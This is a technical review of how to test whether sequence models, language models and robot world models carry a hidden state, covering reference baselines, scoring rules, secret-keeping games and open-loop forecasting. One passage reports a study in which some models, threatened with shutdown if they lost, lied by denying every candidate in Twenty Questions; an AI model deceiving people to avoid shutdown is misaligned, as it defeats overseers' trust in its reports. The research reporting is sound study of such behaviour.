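Computing a ceiling requires knowing the true process, which is a good reason to test on synthetic data. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) shows how to compute a ceiling for different processes. It compares a transformer with a Kalman filter estimated from the training data, a Kalman filter with the true linear parameters, and an oracle particle filter. A particle filter approximates the belief state with many weighted guesses about the state, so it also works when the process is nonlinear.

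The ceiling should be the score of a predictor that is given the equations but not the hidden state. In the worked example, a predictor given the exact value of $x$ would have a one-step error of 1, which no predictor can reach from noisy readings. The reference predictor can also have information the model lacks when the equations differ between sequences. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) tests learned models on systems they did not see in training and compares them with a Kalman filter that uses a model of the system. The learned models have to infer the system from the sequence, so part of the gap between their performance and the filter's comes from not having the equations.

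That comparison reports the error at each time step, which helps show whether a model accumulates information. Such a model should improve as its history grows, but there is no reason to expect this of a memoryless map. In the worked example, the best one-step error falls from 1.681 after one reading to 1.508 after two and 1.487 after three, and then barely changes.

A ceiling also makes small differences easier to measure. Wang and colleagues show that, for one-step prediction, a model's squared error equals the lowest possible error plus the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the ideal ones. This also holds at longer horizons if the ideal forecast uses the same history as the model. On synthetic data, a tester can therefore compare the two forecasts directly, without the noise in the outcomes. With 100 sequences, this comparison would measure the memoryless map's excess error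 of 0.030 at ten steps to within about 14 percent.

The best achievable score on recorded data is unknown, so testers need a substitute for it. Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, computed lower and upper benchmarks for models of river flow. The lower benchmark is the average of 1,000 simulations from a model with random parameters, and the upper benchmark is the same model calibrated to the river. They scored both on a scale where 0 is equivalent to always predicting the average flow and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.47 for the lower benchmark and 0.75 for the upper one. In a tenth of the river basins, the lower benchmark scored above 0.76, because rainfall and temperature determine much of the flow. When a sequence model also receives actions or other driving inputs, its lower benchmark should receive them too, or the model will get credit for information that came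 from those inputs.

A calibrated model is not a true ceiling, since a better model can beat it. The tester should call it the best known score.

### Skill as a share of the possible improvement

With a floor and a ceiling, a tester can put a model's error $E$ on a common scale:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{floor}} - E}{E_{\text{floor}} - E_{\text{ceiling}}}.$$

A model scores 0 if it matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. The scale removes irreducible noise and makes tasks with different units easier to compare. It also gives the same result whether the tester scores against $x$ or the noisy readings, because the extra 1 cancels.

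In the worked example, the memoryless map has a skill of 0.948 at every horizon, since the factor $0.81^k$ cancels too. This predictor has no state, so even a score of 95 percent is not strong evidence of one. For a claim about memory, the memoryless map should replace the floor in the formula. The map then scores 0, the window of two scores 0.88 and the filter scores 1.

The skill stays at 0.948 even though the distance from floor to ceiling falls from 3.779 at one step to 0.567 at ten. At ten steps, the same random error in $E$ therefore changes the skill almost seven times as much as at one step. Seibert and colleagues found that scaled scores can become unrealistically large when the two benchmarks are close, so the raw errors should appear beside the skill.

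### Which error to measure

Expected squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome, even if that average never occurs. For the rotating point, a memoryless map that receives 0.6 minimizes this error by predicting 0.55, halfway between the two possible next observations.

Squared error can also fail to show whether a model has learned a state. Suppose a hidden switch sets the standard deviation of the next value to 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the mean is always zero. A model that tracks the switch and a model that ignores it both forecast zero and have an average squared error of 5. To tell them apart, the tester has to score the whole predicted distribution.

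*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews *strictly proper* scores, which give a forecaster the best expected result only for reporting the true distribution. One is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With the hidden switch, a model that tracks the switch averages 1.97, while a model that ignores it and forecasts the best single bell curve averages 2.22 (lower is better). In the main worked example, the logarithmic score barely separates the models. The filter beats the memoryless map by 0.062 at one step and 0.003 at ten, so changing the score cannot make up for a badly chosen process.

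The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few outliers can dominate the average. The continuous ranked probability score compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the outcome, and *MVG-CRPS* (2024) describes it as more robust. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data. A tester should therefore choose the score before seeing the results and use it for every reference predictor.

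Scoring each step separately can also miss impossible paths. A model might predict the right distribution at every step but generate paths that jump between two futures that never mix. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that one-dimensional scores cannot detect such errors, and describes the energy score, which extends the ranked probability score to several values at once.

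The choice of score also depends on how much errors in timing should count. If a forecast of a sine wave is perfect except that it runs a quarter of a cycle late, its squared error is twice that of always guessing zero. *BrainDyn* (2026) therefore uses dynamic time warping, which aligns the two series before comparing them. Nascimento and colleagues used the soft version from *Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017). Instead of scoring only the alignment with the smallest total error, it takes a smooth minimum over all alignments, which makes the score usable for training.

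The raw soft dynamic time warping score is hard to interpret. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that it can be negative and that, with squared distances, a series is never its own closest match. For example, two identical flat series of length two have three alignments of zero cost, so their score is $-\gamma \ln 3$, where $\gamma$ sets the amount of smoothing. The paper proposes subtracting half of each series' score against itself, so that identical series score zero.

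A more serious objection to time warping in tests of state is that it forgives timing errors, and in an oscillating process the timing of the swing is a large part of the latent state. A model that learned the usual shape of the wave but does not track the phase of this particular wave may therefore score well. *TimeSynth* (2026) avoids this by reporting errors in amplitude, frequency and phase separately. A tester who uses time warping should also report squared error, and should recompute the floor under time warping.

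### What to print for every test

For each horizon, a report should give the model's raw error next to the floor, the memoryless map, the window model, the ceiling, and either persistence or its mixture with the average, whichever is stronger. If the data repeat in cycles, the report should also include a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. When a test supplies only a stored state, the memoryless map should receive the last observation before the cut.

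The window model should have about the same capacity as the model under test. When Anand and colleagues compared networks with and without one kind of input, they set the input to zero instead of removing it, so that both networks had the same number of parameters.

A difference between two predictors' scores needs an uncertainty interval, computed over several training runs with both predictors tested on the same sequences. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, gives 95 percent intervals for pairwise comparisons of models. It also reports a win rate and a skill score against the seasonal naive forecast. *t0* (2026) points out that a model's win rate changes when other models are added to the benchmark, while its skill score does not. A win rate also doesn't show how large each win is, so it is a poor substitute for the errors.

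Finally, a report of no difference needs a positive control, a case where the same test should find one. Anand and colleagues found that telling a model when its sensors would next update did not improve its forecasts of the walking robots. They then built a system in which the update also applied a waiting command, so the update's timing changed the motion. Between two versions with different update times, the true velocities differed by up to 9.14 units. The forecasts differed by 7.31 with the timing information and 3.02 without it, so the test could detect the effect when it existed.

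## Reusing a stored state without new input

Once the reference scores are in place, a tester can run state reuse, the simplest test that withholds input. The tester saves the states that the model encodes while it receives observations, then removes the observations and has the model produce outputs from the saved states alone. An error well below the no-information floor shows that the states contain information about the particular sequence. As a check, the tester can swap in states from another sequence, and the outputs should then match that sequence.

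Passing this test doesn't show what kind of information the states hold. Nascimento and colleagues included state reuse among the World Machine tests because a model that only manipulates incoming sensor data would do badly without that data. This is true of a model that stores nothing, but a model whose state contains a copy of the latest observation can pass by applying a memoryless map to the copy. On Toy1D, where the measurement can closely resemble the position, such a copy could be nearly enough.

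### Ruling out a copied observation

One way to fix the test is to ask for a quantity that the last observation does not contain. For the rotating point, a state that holds only the current observation, 0.6, reproduces that observation perfectly, but the second coordinate could be either 0.8 or −0.8. The best guess is 0, with a squared error of 0.64. A state that holds copies of the last two observations still passes the test.

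Adding a delay before the question rules out a state that only copies the last few frames. Suppose a light flashes red or green, 20 identical grey frames follow, and the tester then asks for the colour. Such a state contains only grey, so the colour can't be recovered from it. A transformer that keeps its key-value cache can still look up the vectors from the first frame, so the delay tests retrieval rather than whether the model carried the colour forward from step to step.

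The tester can also withhold the question until the model has finished encoding the input. If the question is predictable, such as whether a number is greater than five, the model can store a single yes or no and discard the number. If any question about the number may follow, the state has to contain the number or something equivalent to it. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the saved state, because otherwise the answer to one question would become input for the next.

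A model that stores every observation in its state would pass all these versions of the test. Reusing the state can therefore show that the model retained information and can retrieve it, but not that the model condensed it into a compact state.

### A number that never appears in the text

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that many memory tests for language models leave the key information in the input text, where the model can look it up. They instead asked about something that never appeared in the text. The user tells the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it, the model replies that it has done so, and the user asks whether the number is, for example, 4. They asked each question in a separate chat.

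If the model holds a number $x$ that does not depend on the question, and answers truthfully, the probability of a "yes" to candidate $i$ is the probability that $x = i$. Over all the candidates,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1.$$

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, with 200 trials for each question. Eleven had sums below 0.05, so they answered "no" to almost every question. Three had sums near 1: LLaMA-3.1-8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and LLaMA-3.1-405B (1.195). The other three had sums between 0.2 and 0.65. Neither size nor recency explains the pattern, since the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both had sums of 0.

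A truthful player with a secret must produce a sum of 1, but so does a model that stores nothing and says "yes" to each candidate one time in ten. A tester can tell them apart by asking each of the ten questions in a separate copy of the same chat. The player with a secret says "yes" in exactly one copy, while the model without one does so only 39 percent of the time and says "no" in all ten copies 35 percent of the time.

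The August version of GPT-4o appears to be a model of this kind. It output "yes" for 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, for 6 in 20 percent and for 8 in 12.5 percent. At the rates Huang and colleagues report, ten copies of one chat, each asked about a different number, would produce exactly one "yes" only about half the time.

These rates are stronger evidence than the sum. The chat has the same wording in every trial up to the question, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) emphasises that identical text puts a model in the same internal state. If that state had contained the number 7, a truthful model would have said "yes" to 7 every time. The variation must have arisen after the question, when the model produced its answer.

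The sum near 1 was probably a coincidence, because the sum depended heavily on the range of numbers. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 2.025 for numbers up to 9, and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

Lowering the temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is, makes the game harder to interpret. At a temperature of 0.1, this model answered "yes" to 7 in 89.5 percent of trials, and its sum was 0.985. In this game, a model that always answers "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else behaves the same as one that has chosen 7. A tester would need different questions, such as whether the number is even, to tell them apart.

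### Missing secrets and denied secrets

A sum far from 1 could also come from a model that has a secret and lies about it. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lying to Win* that this can happen. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model had to write its selected object in every reply, which recorded its choice. They then copied the chat and asked about a different candidate in each copy. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42 percent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 percent. GPT-4o never did, and none of the three did without a threat or a penalty.

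Nothing comparable in the number game would lead a model to answer falsely about a stored number, so the sums near 0 more likely mean that the model stored none. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer "no" because they estimate that each guess has only a one in ten chance of being right. Their suggestion does not explain why GPT-4o's sum was also 0 when the only options were 1 and 2.

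The best control is to tell the model the secret and ask the same questions. Shkolnikov did this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When the instructions instead named option 8 as the secret choice, about 99.9 percent of the answer probability went to option 8. The models could therefore retrieve a secret stated in their text, so a retrieval failure does not explain the scattered answers when they were told to choose for themselves.

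### Contradictions in the yes-no game

Asking about different properties of one secret is a stricter test than asking for a single guess. In Huang and colleagues' yes-no game, the model responds that it has an object in mind, then answers up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. The game ends when no object could fit all the answers, for example if they describe it as both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

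The test consisted of 200 games with each of two models from 2024. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never completed a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5 percent of its games.

Huang and colleagues' control runs cast doubt on their conclusion that the main obstacle is keeping a hidden object in mind. When they named the object for GPT-4o at every step, it completed only 21 percent of games, and the average number of questions it lasted fell slightly to 68. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects, it completed 27.5 percent and lasted 88 questions on average. Since GPT-4o still failed nearly three quarters of games with this information, most of these contradictions must come from errors in comparing objects or applying the rankings. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether the model had chosen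 an object.

### Choices made after the question

Asking a model directly for its secret avoids errors of comparison. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this after every turn of a guessing game by copying the chat and asking, in the copy, which of ten candidates the model had selected. When the candidates were numbers, GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43 percent of turns and at least once in every game. Yet a second model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers in the game itself.

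Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question is new input, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading it, not what its earlier state contained. In his experiments, reports changed in a similar way when the text contained no choice and hardly changed when it did, so there may have been no belief to drift.

Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its later reports close to its first. The reported choice then changed on 14 percent of turns instead of 37 percent, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. Steadier reports are therefore not enough to show that the reported choice controls the model's other answers.

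A model can get a perfect score even if it chooses its numbers late. In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model is told to think of four numbers and then to duplicate, move and discard them. The steps guarantee that the last remaining number equals one the model set aside earlier. Among models that answered without written reasoning, the best reached 26 percent, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, succeeded in all 150 trials. But a reasoning model can pick four numbers and work through every step after the final question, so its success does not show that it had chosen any numbers earlier.

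### Hangman with and without private notes

Whether a chat model could hold an unwritten secret depends on where its state is stored. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the key-value cache is a deterministic function of the text and the model's weights, so it can't record a random choice that the model never wrote down.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, state this limitation as a theorem about agents that see only the visible chat. Suppose two secret words fit everything said so far but require different replies to the next guessed letter. The agent sees the same chat in either case, so its reply has the same probabilities and cannot always be right for both words. They conclude that such an agent cannot guarantee both that its replies fit one fixed secret and that the chat leaves other secrets possible.

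This conclusion is too strong. The proof only excludes a secret that can differ between two chats with the same visible text. A host that uses the word "planet" in every game always answers consistently, even though the visible text leaves other words possible until the guesses rule them out. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models for the secret, GPT-OSS-120B most often answered "planet" and GPT-OSS-20B most often answered "python".

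In the practical test, a program guessed four letters, and the chat was then copied. In one copy, the program asked the model for the word. In the others, it asked about five candidates, checking whether each was the word. All five fitted the game so far, and one was the word revealed in the first copy. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and no other, and had not leaked the word earlier. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

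| What the Hangman host can see | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible chat only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Chat and all its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Chat and private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Chat and private notes, rewritten when the model decides to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model a private place to write, but only if the model used it. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, passed at most 14 percent of Hangman games because the secret was never in the conversation. Notes were less effective in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. With notes rewritten every turn, GPT-OSS-120B passed 96 percent of those games, but Qwen3-32B passed only 18 percent. Without notes, Qwen3-32B often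 revealed the illness.

With private notes, the model receives the secret as text at every turn, so passing the test shows that the whole system can keep a secret, but not that the network can carry one without writing it down.

The same applies to newer products that keep a model's private reasoning between turns. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI now lets developers do this, and newer Claude models do it by default. Earlier chat products often discarded the reasoning. When Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary gave GALAXY as the secret word. On the next turn, the summary gave JUNGLE, and Gemini's reply was that the word had no A.

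### Consistent answers without a secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host thinks of a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check which ones still fit after every reply.

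In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six replies were consistent only with 73685. The player guessed that number, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT gave one in four of the five games, each time contradicting most or all of its earlier replies. In the fifth game, it replied that it had forgotten the number.

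As in the yes-no game, scoring errors could explain some of this, and Kocakir and Ugurdag did not run a control in which ChatGPT could see a number. But occasional scoring errors would not explain why the number ChatGPT named in one game was inconsistent with all eight of its replies.

Their simulations show that a host can play a consistent game without having a secret number. One such host randomly picks a number that fits its earlier replies at each turn and answers as if that were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and players need 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real secret. To stay consistent, the host must check its history very reliably. A host that checks its history on 95 percent of turns and ignores it on the rest contradicts itself in 12 percent of games. Another host without a secret always gives the reply that leaves the most numbers possible.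 It is just as consistent as the first, but players need 8.37 guesses.

Someone who can copy the chat can detect the random host by asking about each remaining number in a separate copy, because the host chooses again in each one. An ordinary player sees only one game, so they need proof created before the first guess. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server draw the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which the player can check at the end. Code then scores the guesses. This makes the game fair, but the model no longer has to remember anything.

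## Predicting many steps ahead without new input

State reuse shows what a model has retained about a past moment. Open-loop prediction tests whether the model can also advance its state without new observations. The tester gives the model a sequence of observations and then stops the input. The model predicts the next observation, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this up to the chosen horizon. A model with an explicit state can instead advance the state directly and predict an observation from each new state.

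Developers more often train and score models with *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives the true past before every prediction. Suppose a quantity shrinks by a tenth at each step and then gets a random push, and its current value is 2. The best forecast is 1.8, but the next value is 2.5. With teacher forcing, the model receives 2.5 and predicts 2.25 for the following step. In open loop, it receives its own forecast of 1.8 and predicts 1.62. If the true value is then 3.0, the error is 0.75 with teacher forcing and 1.38 in open loop.

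A teacher-forced score doesn't show this build-up of error because each prediction starts from the true previous value: the sixteenth, for example, is made from the true fifteenth value. Wang and colleagues prove that if the statistics of the process don't change over time, the teacher-forced error of the best one-step predictor is the same at every horizon. The same is true of a bad one-step predictor.

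*ROTE* (2026) states that the chance of forecasting a whole sequence of symbols correctly is the product of the chances of getting each symbol right when all the earlier ones were right. If each of those chances is 99 percent, the model forecasts 100 symbols without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

### How error grows in a perfect model

The quantity in the example follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

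with $a = 0.9$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and it is independent from step to step. The model observes $x_t$ exactly, and nothing else matters for the future, so there is no hidden state to miss. The best forecast for $K$ steps ahead is $a^K x_t$.

Each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds new noise. In the example, the first error was 0.7 and the second push was 0.75, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.38. The new noise is independent of the old error, so their variances add. If $R_K$ is the mean squared error at $K$ steps, then $R_K = a^2 R_{K-1} + \sigma^2$, starting from $R_1 = \sigma^2$. Applying this repeatedly gives

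$$R_K = \sigma^2\left(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(K-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 - a^{2K}}{1 - a^2}.$$

If $a = 1$, the sum is $K\sigma^2$. The formula is the one for the Kalman filter's forecasts with a starting error of zero.

Wang and colleagues checked it on 4,096 simulated sequences with $a = 0.9$. They fitted the coefficient once by minimizing the one-step error, which gave 0.9001, and once by minimizing the average error over eight open-loop steps, which gave 0.8930.

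| Steps ahead | Teacher forcing | Open loop, one-step training | Open loop, eight-step training | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.813 | 1.813 | 1.807 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 3.007 | 3.009 | 2.992 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 4.298 | 4.300 | 4.280 |
| 16 | 0.998 | 5.100 | 5.101 | 5.073 |

The open-loop error grows fivefold even though the model is essentially perfect. A predictor with the true coefficient has the same errors to three decimal places. Training on longer forecasts doesn't help, because the model has only one coefficient, which one-step data already determine. By sixteen steps, the forecast is only about 3 percent better than always guessing zero.

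These forecasts are averages, but many video and language models produce random samples. To sample here, a model adds fresh noise to the forecast at every step. If the noise is Gaussian and the model has the right coefficient and noise variance, the sampled paths have exactly the right distribution. A sampled path and the true path are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared error between them is $2R_K$. At four or more steps ahead, even this perfect sampler scores worse than always guessing zero. A tester should therefore average many sampled paths before computing a squared error, or score the whole predicted distribution.

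### When repeating a correct average goes wrong

For the linear rule, repeating the one-step average gives the correct average at every horizon. This fails for many nonlinear rules. Wang and colleagues give the example

$$x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the current value is 0, the average next value is also 0, so a perfect one-step model predicts 0. In open loop, the model squares its own prediction and predicts 0 again.

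The true next value, however, is $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which is almost never exactly 0. The process then squares this value, so the result is positive whatever the sign of $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. The true average two steps ahead is therefore the average of $\varepsilon^2$, which is 1. The repeated forecast of 0 has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 3 for a forecast of 1.

The process soon grows towards infinity, so it would make a poor benchmark, but two steps are enough to show the problem. The model has the exact rule for the average and observes the whole state, but its prediction is wrong because it replaces the possible next values with their average. A model that samples the noise, squares each result and then averages the paths would get the right answer.

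Growing error alone is therefore not evidence of a missing state. The tester has to compare the error with the oracle ceiling at the same horizon. With the rotating point, the memoryless map's error at four steps was about 70 times that of the window model. This suggested a missing state, because the growth in error expected from a perfect model would not explain so large a gap.

### Mistakes that the model adds

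Real models are not exact, and their own mistakes compound along with the noise. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of the standard bound. Suppose a model's one-step error is never more than $\epsilon$, and one step of the model never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$. After $K$ steps, the forecast is off by at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

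With $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the upper limit on the error is 0.1 if $L$ = 0.9, 1 if $L$ = 1, and about 1,380 if $L$ = 1.1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three patterns. The actual error may be much smaller, but these limits show why two models with equal one-step accuracy can have very different errors after many steps.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D and trained it twice, once with teacher forcing and once on its own eight-step forecasts. The data were ten simulated 20-second walks, each held out once for testing. One step ahead, the teacher-forced model had about 10 percent less error than the other model. At 100 steps, or two seconds, it had twice as much error, and at 368 steps five times as much. From step 29, it was less accurate than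 a forecast that repeated the last known state.

The teacher-forced model failed because of how it advanced the state, not because it lacked information. Its input included the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and body velocity for the last 32 steps, which is most of what determines the next movement. Singh started two copies of a model from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they moved apart. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew by about 84 percent per second, while in models trained on eight steps it shrank by about a third. During teacher forcing, a network never receives its own slightly wrong predictions as input, so it has no opportunity to learn to correct them.

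This explanation does not fit the checkpoint that the original developers released. Its forecasts were accurate even though small differences grew about as fast as in the one-step models. The developers had used far more data, possibly including the test walks.

Even the better model, which was trained on its own forecasts, beat a simple baseline only on longer forecasts. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, its error in the robot's position was 0.51 metres, while assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 metres. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) had found in an earlier analysis of the same model that holding the last state was not the hardest baseline at 368 steps. Predicting the training average gave a normalized error of 0.94, compared with 1.1 for holding the last state. The better model's error was 0.54 and the teacher-forced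 model's was 3.8.

A mistake in the test code can also look like a failure of the model. The developers' evaluation program supplied each joint command one step late. On their own checkpoint, this raised the error by 55 percent for predictions one step ahead and by 37 percent for predictions 32 steps ahead. Singh noticed the shift because the joint commands were all zero in the rows where the recording restarted, which showed how the commands lined up with the states.

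### Cutting off the sensors

Some systems lose all their sensors at once, but in many others the sensors report at different times. Anand and colleagues compared two versions of the open-loop test on three simulated walking robots. The fast sensors updated at every step, and the slow ones, which measured body velocity, updated about every ten steps. Between updates, the model received the slow sensors' last reading again.

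In the *cut-off* version, the model received no new readings after the forecast began. When a sensor was due to update, the program replaced the old reading with the model's prediction. In the *sensor-faithful* version, the program replaced it with the true measurement, but only after scoring the model's prediction for that step. Both versions ran for 50 steps, and the score was again skill relative to holding the last reading from before the forecast.

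Only the version with the sensors cut off tests whether a model can advance a state by itself for 50 steps. In the sensor-faithful version, the model receives about five true velocity readings during those steps, so it never has to go much more than ten steps without one. On the Ant robot, the models scored 0.79 to 0.85 with the sensors cut off and 0.85 to 0.92 with live readings.

A cut-off score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. If a reading from 50 steps ago is unrelated to the current value, repeating it gives twice the squared error of always predicting the average, so predicting the average would score 0.5.

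A model that receives the robots' recorded actions during a forecast can also infer something about the robots' movements without sensor input, because the actions came from trained controllers that responded to those movements. A tester can avoid this leak by choosing the actions at random or fixing them in advance.

Anand and colleagues also checked whether one-step training limited their models. They trained some models further on 50-step forecasts and others for just as long with teacher forcing. Training on the longer forecasts raised the score by only 0.004 on average. However, they ran this comparison with live readings, which leave errors little time to build up. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Singh's much larger effect.

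### Two worlds that look the same

An average score can hide whether a model has understood a particular hidden cause. Anand and colleagues therefore built pairs of runs that were identical until a hidden difference in timing took effect. The system was a moving object whose velocity followed

$$v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + u_{t+1},$$

where $u$ is the command currently in force. As in the positive control described earlier, a new command took effect only when the velocity sensor updated. The two runs had the same starting point and the same sequence of random commands, but the sensor next updated at step 37 in one and at step 44 in the other.

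The observations were identical in both runs until step 37. After that, the commands differed and the true velocities diverged. The test measured the largest gap between the model's two forecasts. A model that missed the timing difference would produce nearly the same forecast for both runs.

| What the model received | Separation, sensors cut off | Separation, live readings |
|---|---|---|
| Last readings | 1.36 | 8.36 |
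| Last readings and their age | 3.02 | 8.42 |
| Last readings, their age and the time to the next update | 7.31 | 7.67 |
| True separation | 9.14 | 9.14 |

The timing information made a large difference when the sensors were cut off. It did not help with live readings, because the new velocity measurement shows that a new command has taken effect. The model that received only the readings and their age still separated the runs to some extent, probably because the age resets to zero at the update and so shows when it happens.

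Anand and colleagues ran the same test on a system where commands took effect at once, so the sensor's timing had no influence on the motion and the true separation was zero. No model's forecasts separated by more than 0.48, so the models were not simply reacting to a changed input.

Matched runs are a good design for testing state, since a model that depends only on the current observation must give the same forecast for both runs. This experiment tests something narrower, because the model received the time to the next update at every step and did not have to remember it. A tester could test memory by giving the model the update time only once, early in the sequence. The results should also include the ordinary forecast error alongside the separation between forecasts, since two forecasts can be the right distance apart and both be wrong.

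### Robots that act without seeing

Forecasting without input is useful when a robot loses its camera. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested two controllers for a simulated robot arm, giving them a new observation only every 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 control steps. The first controller planned with a world model that predicts how an encoded camera image will change after each action. Between observations, it kept updating its predicted state and made a new plan from it at every step. The second was a version of π0, a policy that maps images and a written instruction directly to actions. It produced a list of 50 actions, enough for 25 control steps, and carried them out in order between observations.

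On four tasks similar to those in training, such as closing a tap instead of opening it, the planner succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with up to ten blind steps, while the policy succeeded less than 30 percent of the time. Both failed with 25 blind steps.

Most of this gap is not due to the missing observations. Even with a new observation at every step, the policy succeeded only 25 percent of the time on these tasks, while the planner succeeded 98.8 percent of the time. The planner also had help from subgoals taken from an expert's run of the same episode, each about five steps ahead of the planner's predicted position.

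A fairer comparison is between the planner with and without regular observations. Its success rate fell by less than nine percentage points over ten blind steps, which suggests that it could keep updating a useful state for that long. The expert's subgoals may account for part of this, because they show where things should be at each stage. But subgoals alone were not enough in a related experiment with observations at every step, where a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained world model succeeded in only 0.8 percent of episodes. The blind experiment lacks a persistence baseline, which would be a planner that treats the last image as current until the next one arrives.

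The planner did much worse when its only target was an image of the finished task. On sixteen tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps, it succeeded in 23 percent of episodes when it received only the first observation, and in 30 percent when it received a new observation at every step. It failed mainly because it planned only five steps ahead, too few to identify which actions would eventually lead to a distant target. Planning thirty steps ahead raised the success rates to 36 percent without new observations and 52 percent with them.

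Alrasheed and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. The planner still looked only five steps ahead, and its success rate fell from 92 to 41 percent when they moved the target from five to twenty steps away. Failing a task is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the state.

A state can also go out of date. *CAP* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that climbed four stairs with its camera covered and then stepped onto flat ground. Its internal state still indicated stairs, so it took one extra high step before walking normally. A version not prepared for an unreliable state took two extra high steps. Carrying a state was harmful here because nothing corrected it when the ground changed.

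A system can limit the damage from prediction errors by using predictions only while they seem reliable. The system in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a world model to fill in the view from a failed external camera while a camera on the robot's wrist still works. If every camera fails, the system has no live image to check the world model against, and it only extends the recent motion in the images for a short time.

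### Do better forecasts mean better control?

A robot that receives regular measurements may not need accurate long forecasts. Raghavan and Singh (2026) studied this in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, using a simulated wheeled robot that followed a figure-eight path. The robot estimated its position from its wheel rotations, though this estimate drifted, and from occasional landmark sightings. Raghavan and Singh compared six methods of estimating position under 24 sensing conditions, such as noisier measurements or longer periods without landmarks.

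Each method received three scores: its position error on a recorded drive with landmark measurements, its position error after 20 steps (two seconds) without them, and how closely the robot followed the path when the method supplied the position to the controller.

The error with measurements ranked the methods much as the driving test did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation for the error without measurements was 0.77. Picking the method with the smallest error without measurements gave the wrong choice in 18 of the 24 conditions, compared with 5 for the error with measurements. A random choice among the six methods would be wrong about 20 times. Most wrong choices increased the tracking error only slightly, however. The average increase was 2.7 centimetres, compared with 0.5 centimetres for choices based on the error with measurements.

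Long forecasts were much less accurate than short ones only when the method received no measurements. At 80 steps, the correlation was 0.90 with measurements at every step and 0.32 with none. At five steps, it was at least 0.90 in both cases.

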